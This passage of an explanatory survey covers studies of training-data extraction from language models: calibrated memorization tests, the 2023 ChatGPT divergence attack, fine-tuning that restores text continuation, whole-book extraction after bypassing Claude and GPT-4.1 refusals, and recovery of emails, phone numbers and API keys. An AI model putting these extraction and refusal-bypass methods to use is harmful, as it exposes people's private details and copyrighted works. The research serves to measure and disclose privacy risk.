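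Models could still complete some deleted passages mainly because similar text remained in the training data. Some of the passages had near-duplicates, and others survived in shorter pieces. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the new model completed only about 1% of them. Some passages were also predictable, such as counting sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, in which many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one leaves many others.

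Liu and colleagues then built training data to defeat the usual definition of membership, under which a text counts as a member if it shares a sequence of some minimum length $n$ with the training data. In one method, which they applied to six target texts, they fine-tuned a model on many pieces of the target text, each shorter than $n$. The model learned to complete the text, although no piece was long enough to count as a match. Cutting a text into such pieces requires having the text, so they argue that a sound definition of membership has to cover the information used to prepare the data as well as the strings in it.

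They also distinguish completion from extraction. A model completes a passage if it produces the right continuation. This counts as extraction only if someone has also shown that the passage was in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues dispute this argument in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They argue that near-duplicates should count as training data, because training on a slightly different copy still exposes the model to the content. They also argue that extraction can be reliable evidence of memorization if researchers first measure how well the model completes similar text that it can't have memorized.

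Their test works by ranking. The researcher takes $N$ passages from outside the training data that resemble the passage in question in source, format and length, and scores all of them in the same way. For a candidate passage $s$, they compute

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of outside passages that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}.$$

If 4 of 5,000 outside passages score at least as high as the candidate, $\hat p$ is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. The researcher chooses a cutoff in advance and claims memorization only when $\hat p$ is at or below it. If the outside passages are comparable to the candidate, the cutoff limits how often the test flags a passage that the model never trained on.

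Comparison with unseen text matters most for short strings. When few false positives were allowed, a 10-token ending counted as memorized only if OLMo 2 32B gave it a probability above 0.95, because the model also predicted many unseen endings easily. For a 50-token ending, the threshold was about 0.000009. At a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting the false positives, the test found memorization in 2.64% of Wikipedia passages with 50-token endings and 1.06% with 10-token endings. Without calibration, the shorter endings would have appeared far more memorized.

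Calibration can also show that a method provides no evidence. One earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen text. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B, but it also worked for a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

Suitable comparison text isn't always available. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors, but a new book may quote old text. They compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they had to remove such passages. After that, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* met the standard for memorization in the 70-billion-parameter model. Only one passage of another novel, *Killer Instinct*, met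 it. The Sherlock Holmes stories have no close match because Arthur Conan Doyle died in 1930.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that near-duplicates explain much of the 40%, and Liu and colleagues describe many of the remaining passages as members under a different definition. Calibration works well for predictable text but less well for a dataset built from fragments to evade detection, because a model trained on it could complete a text with high probability without having seen a near-copy. A developer might do this to hide its use of a text, but it is unlikely to happen by accident.

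The definition makes little difference to the people in the data. Suppose a company deletes every exact copy of Odile Farrant's signature, but a few emails still contain "O. Farrant, 555-0142". A search for the full signature would find nothing, but a model could still give out her number.

### Ordinary prompts and targeted ones

The prefix test shows what a model can reproduce, but few users start a conversation with 50 tokens of training data. Barmina and colleagues compared it with more ordinary prompts on three open models: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma with further training, mostly on Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. Some prompts were everyday sentences written by volunteers. Others came from sources that resembled the training data but weren't in it. The researchers removed any sentence that occurred in the model's training data. For OLMo 3, they removed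 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences.

The researchers collected about 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and counted those containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. They tested DFM Decoder against both its English and Danish training data, so each range covers four results.

| Prompt | Outputs with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
| --- | --- |
| Everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
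| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| One common word | 3.3% to 10.9% |
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Repeated attempts raise all the rates. Sampling ten outputs for each prompt produced at least one long copy for 3.3% to 7.2% of the everyday sentences and 21.1% to 35.9% of the true prefixes.

The 41.4% comes from OLMo 3, and most of the copied text inspected in those outputs was code or coding exercises. Unprompted models can also reproduce rare text, not just boilerplate. In 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, the copied run began with a 50-token string that occurred only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% of its outputs after true prefixes. These strings aren't necessarily private.

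Someone looking for a particular record needs the model to continue that record's text correctly, which happened much less often. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs after a true prefix reproduced the next 50 tokens of the same document. Most of the long copies in this test came from other documents. Barmina and colleagues also broke down the targeted results by how often the passage occurred in the training data. The number of prompts in each group is in brackets.

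| Model and training data | One copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 or more copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma, English | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, English | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3, English | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

The highest rates come from very few passages. Comma's 48.5% comes from 26 prompts with ten outputs each, and the ten outputs from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Replacing one passage that always failed with one that always succeeded would raise the rate by nearly four points. The 100% for Danish comes from two prompts. Even if the model could complete only 22% of such passages, it would complete both of two randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty.

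OLMo 3 has a much larger group of repeated passages, and it reproduced only 2.8% of them. These results agree in direction with Carlini and colleagues' finding that models reproduce repeated text more often, but the size of the effect clearly differs between models and datasets. The rates of 0.6% to 0.9% for passages that appear once in the training data of Comma and DFM Decoder are more reliable, because each comes from more than 900 passages.

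DFM Decoder also shows that memorized text can fade slowly during further training. Its further training used 30 billion tokens, a third of them from Comma's original data. When given true prefixes from that data, DFM Decoder produced a long copy in 11.4% of its outputs, compared with 13.6% for Comma.

All three were base models, which continue text and haven't been trained as chat assistants. The everyday sentences also weren't a sample of what real users type, so the rates may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

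### Text in front of the prefix

Commercial products usually place other text before a user's words, such as instructions or retrieved documents. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text changes what a model can reproduce. The researchers gave three open chat models the beginning of each of 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile, either alone, after the most similar document in a collection of 67,655, or after the least similar one. They then computed the probability each model assigned to the true next 32 tokens.

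Added text lowered the number of extractable passages overall, but most passages that were extractable without it stayed extractable. Most changes occurred among passages close to the cutoff, with more falling below it than rising above it. Some passages became extractable only when another document came first, so a test with bare prefixes would miss them. The added text made much less difference with 128-token prefixes than with 32-token prefixes.

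An operator therefore can't rely on retrieved documents to suppress strongly memorized text. The results are weaker evidence of how many passages an attacker could obtain, because the cutoff was low. Satvaty and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the logarithm of its probability was above −16, or about one in nine million. At that probability, an attacker would need about 20 million attempts for a 90% chance of success. Some passages near the cutoff may be predictable rather than memorized. The passages that stayed extractable with every kind of context are the more serious finding, especially those far above the cutoff, which almost never changed status when another document came first.

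## Tests on commercial models whose training data is secret

OpenAI, Google and other companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret. If ChatGPT produces a passage that looks memorized, outside testers can't search the training data for it, as the auditors of open models did, and have to rely on indirect evidence.

### Checking a passage without the training data

The simplest way to check whether a model's output came from its training data is to search the web for it. Commercial models train largely on public web pages, so a distinctive passage that appears in both the output and a web page was probably in the training data. But a person has to run each search and read the results, which limits a study to a few thousand outputs at most.

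Nasr and colleagues automated the check in 2023. They merged four public training sets, including the Pile, into a 9-terabyte stand-in for the secret data and indexed it the same way they had indexed the open models' data. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine. A tester can also compare the model's output with a known text, such as a novel that appears in common training sets.

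All of these checks depend on the length of the match. Nine terabytes of text is roughly two trillion tokens, so an output has about two trillion places where it could match. Suppose that ten tokens are equally plausible at every step of a passage. There are then $10^{10}$ plausible strings of 10 tokens, far fewer than the places in the collection, so coincidental matches would be common. There are $10^{50}$ plausible strings of 50 tokens, and the chance that an invented one matches anywhere is at most about

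$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{10^{50}} = 2 \times 10^{-38}.$$

This reasoning fails for predictable text, which Nasr and colleagues again left out of their counts.

The stand-in collection misses a lot. Nasr and colleagues took 494 outputs from ChatGPT and searched the web for each by hand. They found 150 online, while the collection contained only 70. This makes models harder to compare, because the collection may resemble one model's training data more than another's. Mistral 7B, for example, produced 13 times as many distinct matching strings as Falcon 7B, a model of the same size. Nasr and colleagues thought this difference was too large to come from the collection alone, but smaller differences could come from it.

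A more serious limit for privacy is that these checks work only for text available outside the company, so the most private leaks are the hardest to confirm. Suppose a developer had trained a chatbot on the private mail archive that contains Odile Farrant's signature. A tester who extracted the signature would not find it through a web search or in a public collection, and so could not tell whether the chatbot had invented it. Even if the signature were online, it would count only as part of a longer copied passage, because it is shorter than 50 tokens.

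### GPT-2 and the first large check by hand

Carlini and colleagues already faced this problem when they attacked GPT-2 in 2020, because OpenAI had published the model's weights but not the training dataset it had gathered from public web pages.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes an attack on GPT-2 that generated 200,000 samples with each of three methods. One used no prompt, another added randomness at the start of each sample, and the third continued short snippets of web text. The attack first ranked samples by the probability GPT-2 assigned them. This mostly turned up very common text, such as a standard software licence and hundreds of copies of one streaming site's user guidelines, along with phrases the model repeated over and over.

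Comparing GPT-2's probability for a sample with a second measure worked better. One measure was how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the sample. Repetitive text compresses well, so a sample to which GPT-2 gave a high probability but that compressed poorly was a good candidate for memorized text. Another was the probability that a smaller version of GPT-2 gave to the same sample. The smaller model had less capacity to memorize, so a large gap between the two probabilities suggested that the larger model had memorized something rare.

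Carlini and colleagues combined three ways of generating samples with six ways of ranking them, then chose 100 highly ranked samples from each of the 18 combinations. One of four researchers searched the web for each sample, and OpenAI then compared all 1,800 with the real training data. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorized examples, about a third of the total, although the worst combination had a success rate of only 3%.

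Most of the 604 examples were impersonal, such as news, error logs, licences and forum entries. Excluding news stories, 46 contained people's names. Contact details appeared in 32, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Another 35 contained random-looking strings, such as long identifiers, that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

Some of the personal details came from a single training document, so a model can memorize a detail that appears on only one page. The model may still have seen that detail many times, because a page can repeat a string and GPT-2's training passed over the data about 12 times. In one case, the model output a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number together. The person had posted them as contact information for a software project, so they weren't secret, but the model could output them in a conversation unrelated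 to the project.

Checking by hand kept the count low. Nasr and colleagues later generated a billion tokens from GPT-2, searched for the output in their stand-in collection, and found about 166,000 distinct 50-token matches, although one long passage can contain several of these.

### ChatGPT in 2023

ChatGPT was harder to test because it doesn't simply continue the text it receives. After training its chat models on web text, OpenAI trains them further to answer as an assistant and to decline some requests. Nasr and colleagues first tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, with prompts made from random snippets of Wikipedia, which had worked on the open models. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced were part of a 50-token match with the stand-in collection. The rate was at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the conversational training.

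Either ChatGPT had memorized very little, or its chat training kept it from repeating what it had memorized. To find out which, Nasr and colleagues used an unusual prompt that made the model stop behaving as a chat assistant. Training text then made up roughly 3% of its output, about 150 times the earlier rate. They recovered over 10,000 distinct examples with about $200 in queries. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, reports 27,171.

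The recovered text included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, code, research paper abstracts and a bitcoin address. The longest string, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. More than 93% of the strings appeared only once, which suggests that further queries would have found many more. Based on these counts, a statistical estimate put the number of distinct 50-token strings that could be recovered at 1.5 million or more. If ChatGPT behaved like GPT-J, the total would be in the hundreds of millions, but the two are very different kinds of model.

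In 2023, Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of the outputs for anything that looked like personal information and looked up each item in the stand-in collection. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. When an output contained something that looked personal, it was real 85.8% of the time. In the GPT-Neo test on Enron emails, by contrast, nearly all the plausible-looking addresses failed to match. One likely reason is that the Enron prompts were designed to produce email addresses, which a model can easily make up, whereas ChatGPT was reproducing passages that happened to contain contact details.

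The 16.9% figure covers only outputs from the attack, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations reveal someone's details. The category also included web links and social media handles, and the 2023 paper puts the number of individuals affected at dozens. The 2025 version reports a narrower count, in which 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%) contained phone numbers or email addresses. Pattern-matching software produced that count, and it can make mistakes and doesn't show whether a phone number belongs to anyone.

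The researchers could run a prefix test on ChatGPT once they had extracted some of its training text. They took the 1,000 longest memorized strings, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it supplied the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the strings, although it had produced all of them under the unusual prompt. The related model without conversational training completed 75%. Chat training evidently made the text much harder to extract but did not remove it from the weights.

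Developers have the training data, so they can run the prefix test directly. Ahmed and colleagues cite the technical reports on Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. But if a developer tests only the finished chat model, a low score may show only that the model doesn't readily continue text. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also test the model as it was before chat training.

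The same kind of prompt worked much less well on other models. It failed on GPT-4. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 44% of 3,750 outputs departed from the task in the prompt, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were copied, from 23 documents. Open models also departed from the task but almost never went on to reproduce training text. The 150-fold increase found in one model in 2023 therefore can't serve as a general estimate for commercial chatbots.

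The 2025 version also tested an attacker who can pay to train the model further as well as query it. After a small amount of extra training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo went back to continuing text. The share of its output that matched the stand-in collection, excluding text from the extra training, rose from 0.08% to about 17%. For GPT-4, the share rose from 0.6% to about 11%. Given chosen passages, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly supplied the next 50 tokens for over 75% of a set of strings already known to be memorized and for 4% of a set of excerpts from published books. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many of those books were in the training data, so the rate for the ones that were is at least 4%.

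Even this method probably missed some memorized text. It raised the share from zero to 1.4% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, but the share was 4.1% for the version without chat training.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media, a technology news site, then reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag prompts of this kind as violations of its terms of service. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the prompt used in the attack no longer works, but the general weakness remains.

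In January 2024, OpenAI publicly answered a lawsuit from the New York Times, which had given examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called this a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero", as Fortune (2024) reported, and said the Times might have manipulated its prompts. The 0.02% rate on random snippets supports the word "rare" for prompts that aren't designed to extract anything, but it doesn't show that the model had stored little. In the 2025 version, a fine-tuned GPT-4 reconstructed parts of several Times articles.

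### Whole books from four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues did not need a stand-in collection because they chose the text in advance. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still under copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. All thirteen were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that has circulated since 2020, so they were probably in the models' training data.

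In the main runs, the researchers gave the model only a short opening from each book and asked it to continue, so any later text from the book had to come from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 continued only after the researchers bypassed their initial refusals.

To allow for small errors over the length of a book, Ahmed and colleagues defined near-verbatim recall. A program finds the stretches of words that the book $B$ and the output share, in the same order. It joins stretches separated by at most two words and drops any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. The score is

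$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|},$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words in the passages kept and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book. Suppose a model reproduces 60 words correctly, gets one wrong, and then reproduces another 50. All 110 correct words count. If it gets 15 words wrong in the middle instead, the two stretches stay separate and neither counts, because both are shorter than 100 words. The measure therefore leaves out some genuine copying in order to exclude chance resemblance.

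The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the main extraction run, not any earlier attempts to get past refusals.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

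Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model to get as much text as they could, and mostly report the best single run, so these figures don't rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1's figure is 4.0% because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the books from GPT-4.1, but they had to give it more of the original text.

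Most books yielded much less than *Harry Potter*, and recall was 10% or lower in most experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, reproducing at least 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and the out-of-copyright *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. No model reproduced text beyond the opening of *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but that is still about 3,700 words.

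As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and every model failed to continue its opening. This is reassuring, but it is only one book, and because the attempts ended at the opening, they didn't test what the models would have written over hundreds of pages. The length of the matches is stronger evidence, because no model would write thousands of consecutive words of *Harry Potter* by chance.

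The experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product, but on 9 December the method still worked on some of the four systems. Companies change their models and the filters around them, so these percentages apply only to the versions tested during those weeks.

### From famous books to private records

The book experiments show that commercial models can store very long texts and that the safeguards used in 2025 didn't reliably stop the models from reproducing them. But the experiments provide little evidence of how often such a model would reveal a private record.

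Famous novels are copied and quoted all over the web, and models memorize repeated text far more readily. Ahmed and colleagues also picked mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. Recall was usually 10% or less even for these books, so it should be lower still for a text with only one or two copies.

A book is also easier to extract than a private record because the attacker can get a copy of it. Anyone can buy *1984*, type in its first sentence and compare the output with the printed page. Someone who wants Marta Ilvane's discharge note doesn't know how it begins and has no copy to check the output against, so they couldn't easily tell whether a diagnosis and phone number produced by a chatbot were real.

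In other ways, tests on books may understate the risk. Leaking Odile Farrant's email signature takes only about a dozen correct words, but the recall measure ignores passages of fewer than 100. A filter built to recognize published books might also miss an email signature. In early tests, Gemini's service sometimes stopped returning text and cited its rules against reciting copyrighted material.

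The GPT-2 and ChatGPT studies are better evidence about personal details, because their attacks recovered some. But both attacks were untargeted, so they don't show how likely an attacker is to get a particular person's details.

### Song lyrics before a German court

Researchers design their prompts to extract text, so their success rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. A German copyright case provides some evidence from much simpler prompts. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions.

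On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely for GEMA. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, reports that the court found that ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. The court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model is itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It rejected a separate claim that the chatbot had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to their authors, a claim which indicates that at least some of the output was not an exact copy.

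The ruling supports the view that a deployed chatbot can recite memorized text without an elaborate attack. So do the book experiments, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. But the court ruled on particular works and didn't measure how often copying happens. Well-known lyrics are short and appear on many websites, which makes them some of the easiest text to memorize. The case is therefore weak evidence about personal details that appear on only one page.

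The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. The law firm MME (2026) notes that the case could go on to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the decision covers only the nine lyrics.

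In July 2026 the same court also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates music, in a case about six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard some of the academic research on extraction and compared the model's storage of songs to compressed formats such as MP3. They again treated memorization in the model as copying, which contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The Suno judgment wasn't final either when the court announced it.

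## Searches for personal details and credentials

Most of the text that extraction attacks recover, including novels and song lyrics, isn't private. The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT recovered some real contact details, but counting such details can be misleading, because a model may produce a correct detail without having stored it, or the detail may already be on a public web page.

### Recalling an address and guessing it

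Suppose everyone at Pellworth Mutual has an email address made of their first name, a dot and their last name. Anyone who knows that Odile Farrant works there can work out her address. A model given her name and employer can do the same, even if it never trained on the address. If the prompt gives only her name, the model has to recall at least where she works. If her address instead began with "farrant88", the model couldn't infer the digits from a naming rule.

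Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished memorization from association. In their terms, a model has memorized a personal detail if it produces the detail when prompted with the text that preceded it in the training data. It associates the detail with its owner if an attacker without the training data can extract it with their own prompt, usually one containing the owner's name. A model that can only memorize may still output someone's address by accident, but an attacker looking for that person's address wouldn't know what prompt to use.

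Huang and colleagues tested three GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They left out addresses at Enron itself, because the company's naming pattern would have made the test meaningless. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, got 8.8% of the addresses right when given the 200 tokens that preceded each one in training. When given little more than the name, it got at most one right. With a longer prompt laid out like the header of a quoted email, it got 40 right, or 1.24%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was continuing a memorized sequence, since a model that had linked names to addresses shouldn't need the extra layout.

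As a baseline, they also tried that prompt on the same number of Enron addresses that were not in the training data. The model got 0.19% of those right, or about six, so most of the 40 were probably not lucky guesses.

When the attacker also knew the part of the address after the @ sign and the prompt included five example addresses from the same organization, the largest model got 37.1% right. A simple rule that copied the naming pattern got 46.9%, so a high success rate in this kind of test shows very little about what the model has stored.

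Larger models were somewhat better at associating people with their personal details. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model with 20 billion parameters correctly predicted about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers. All these models are small by current standards, and Huang and colleagues warned that the rates might not stay low as models grew.

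### What the attacker already has

Personal details can also leak to attackers who know something about the record. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, defined three attacks by how much the attacker knows:

- **Extraction.** The attacker knows nothing about the training data and collects any personal details the model produces.
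- **Reconstruction.** The attacker has a sentence from the training data with a detail blanked out, and tries to recover it.
- **Inference.** The attacker has the same sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

Suppose a hospital trains a model only on notes about patients with hepatitis C. If a stranger extracts the name "Marta Ilvane" from the model, the name alone reveals her diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker might have a copy of her note with the name removed and try to recover the name. In inference, they might already have narrowed the candidates to the residents of Corrow Street. Inference needs the least memorization because the model only has to assign the right name a higher probability than the others on the list, not one high enough to generate the name unprompted.

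Lukas and colleagues ran these attacks on versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They used the words after the blank as well as those before it, which let them reconstruct up to ten times as many details as earlier attacks had. Their attacker could also see token probabilities.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In 2026, two studies of email addresses and phone numbers reached very different conclusions. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-J-6B with empty email headers 5,000 times and collected an average of 374 distinct addresses that appear in its Enron training data. Luo, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, concluded that models mostly reconstruct these details from clues in the prompt and rarely memorize them.

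Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on names, email addresses and phone numbers from public web text in 32 languages. They first gave the models the 100 tokens that preceded each detail in training. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. For a prompt $p$ and a target detail $s$, they strip out punctuation and spaces, find the longest run of characters that the two share, and divide its length by the length of the target:

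$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}.$$

A score of 0 means that the prompt and the target share no characters, and a score of 1 means that the prompt contains the whole target. For an email address, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores weighted by length. If the prompt contains "Odile Farrant, Pellworth Mutual", an address made from her full name and "pellworth" scores 1. If the prompt gives only her name, the 12 letters of the name match fully, but only one of the nine letters in "pellworth" does, so the score is

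$$\frac{12 \times 1 + 9 \times \tfrac{1}{9}}{12+9} = \frac{13}{21} \approx 0.62.$$

The email addresses that the largest model got right had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers had followed a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by only one or two digits.

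Prompts built around a person's name did even worse. The largest model gave the correct email address about 0.06% of the time. Most of the correct addresses closely resembled the person's name and were at large public providers, especially Gmail.

The best evidence of guessing comes from a further test on 16,826 examples that were not in the training data. At any given level of overlap, the largest model recovered details from these examples about as often as details it had trained on. If it had been relying on memory, it should have done better on the training data.

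### Do data, repetition and models explain the difference?

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because one reports a count and the other reports rates. The 374 addresses are 0.43% of the 86,689 Enron addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues could check for. So a model can output hundreds of real addresses even though any particular one is unlikely to appear.

Those 374 addresses would also all count as low-overlap recoveries, because an empty header shares at most a few letters with any address. This doesn't prove that the model memorized them, because it could have written a common name into the header and then guessed the address from Enron's naming pattern. The overlap measure covers only clues in the prompt, not those the model generates.

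Their data on repetition help to separate the two explanations. The table pools all 63 of their runs.

| Copies in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2 to 3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4 to 5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6 to 13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
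| 14 to 49 (phones: 14 to 45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

If models only guessed the digits of phone numbers, they should recover a number that occurs once about as often as one that occurs 50 times. If every recovered number with five copies or fewer was a guess, guessing succeeds about 1.5% of the time and would account for about 420 of the 1,091 phone numbers recovered. Memorization is the obvious explanation for the other 670 or so. This estimate is rough because the numbers that recur most may be office lines that resemble one another and are easier to guess.

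The same reasoning is weaker for email addresses. A model is more likely to write the names of people who come up often in the emails, so it would also guess their addresses more often, but it would still have learned who they were from the training data.

The overlap measure can also exclude details that a model did memorize. If the prompt mentions Farrant and Pellworth, an address beginning with "farrant88" has an overlap of 0.89, even though the prompt gives no clue to the two digits. A model that got those digits right much more than one time in a hundred would be drawing on memory, but the 0.5 cutoff would discard the result. Success at low overlap is good evidence of memorization, but success at high overlap could come from either memory or guessing. The comparison with unseen details therefore supports Luo and colleagues' conclusion better than the cutoff does.

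Luo and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-J-6B and the Enron emails as a partial test of whether the model and data mattered. When given real training text, GPT-J reproduced 333 addresses (0.95%), close to the 1.08% for their own largest model. Correct answers again had more overlap than wrong ones (0.77 against 0.55), but the gap was smaller. With prompts built around names, GPT-J got only 28 addresses right. So changing the model and data makes little difference to the hit rate when the prompt is about a particular person or record.

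Luo and colleagues had also asked their own models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without mentioning anyone. This was the kind of test most similar to the empty headers, but the repeat didn't include it. For email addresses, they collected 20,000 outputs in each of the 32 languages. The largest model produced only 140 real addresses in those 640,000 outputs, while GPT-J produced 374 in 5,000. Some of the addresses their models produced were generic, such as that of a company's information desk.

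Prompt wording probably explains some of that difference. In Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, ordinary sentences leading up to an address extracted less than a third as many real addresses from GPT-J as empty headers did. Model size can't explain the rest, because Luo and colleagues' largest model is about twice the size of GPT-J. Repetition is a more likely cause. The Enron emails come from one company and the same signatures recur across messages, while an address on the web may appear on only a few pages. This remains an inference, because Luo and colleagues didn't break down their results by number of copies, but Huang and colleagues' control supports it. On Enron, their model recovered addresses from the training data about six times as often as unseen ones, while Luo and colleagues found almost no such difference on web text.

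Both studies are probably right about their own data. The Enron results apply better to someone like Odile Farrant, whose signature appears hundreds of times in one archive. Someone whose address is on a couple of web pages is more like the people in Luo and colleagues' sample, and if a model produces their address, it is quite possibly a guess.

### Keys and passwords in code

Software often uses an API key, a long random string that identifies a customer to an online service and works much like a password. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in code that they publish. Such a key is much better evidence of memorization than an email address, because it doesn't follow from anything else. If a key has 32 random characters and each can take 16 values, there are $16^{32}$ possible keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Suppose a million real keys exist and a model makes up a billion. The chance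 that even one matches is at most about

$$\frac{10^{6} \times 10^{9}}{3.4 \times 10^{38}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-24}.$$

A match shows that the model got the string from somewhere, usually its training data, but the key may not work. Its developer may have cancelled it, or it may be only an example from documentation that other programmers copied into their own code.

*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this problem. It cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with thousands of new credentials appearing every day. In 2023, a project called CodexLeaks audited GitHub's code assistant, Copilot, for personal information and checked the results by searching repositories and by hand. In 2024, Yizhan Huang and colleagues blanked out credentials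 in real source files, asked code-completion tools to fill the gaps, and found that the tools can memorize credentials written directly into code. Because the tools were given the code around each credential, this is closer to a test of discoverable memorization than to an attack by an outsider. A 2025 method called DESEC uses token probabilities to distinguish real keys from invented ones, so it doesn't work on services that return only text.

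Zhao and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with text alone. In the controlled part of their study, they used 100 keys from each of five providers, including OpenAI, Google and the payment company Stripe. They describe the keys as collected in one place and generated in another. They placed each key in a snippet of code, fine-tuned three open models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on the snippets, and then tried to recover the keys with prompts that resembled the surrounding code.

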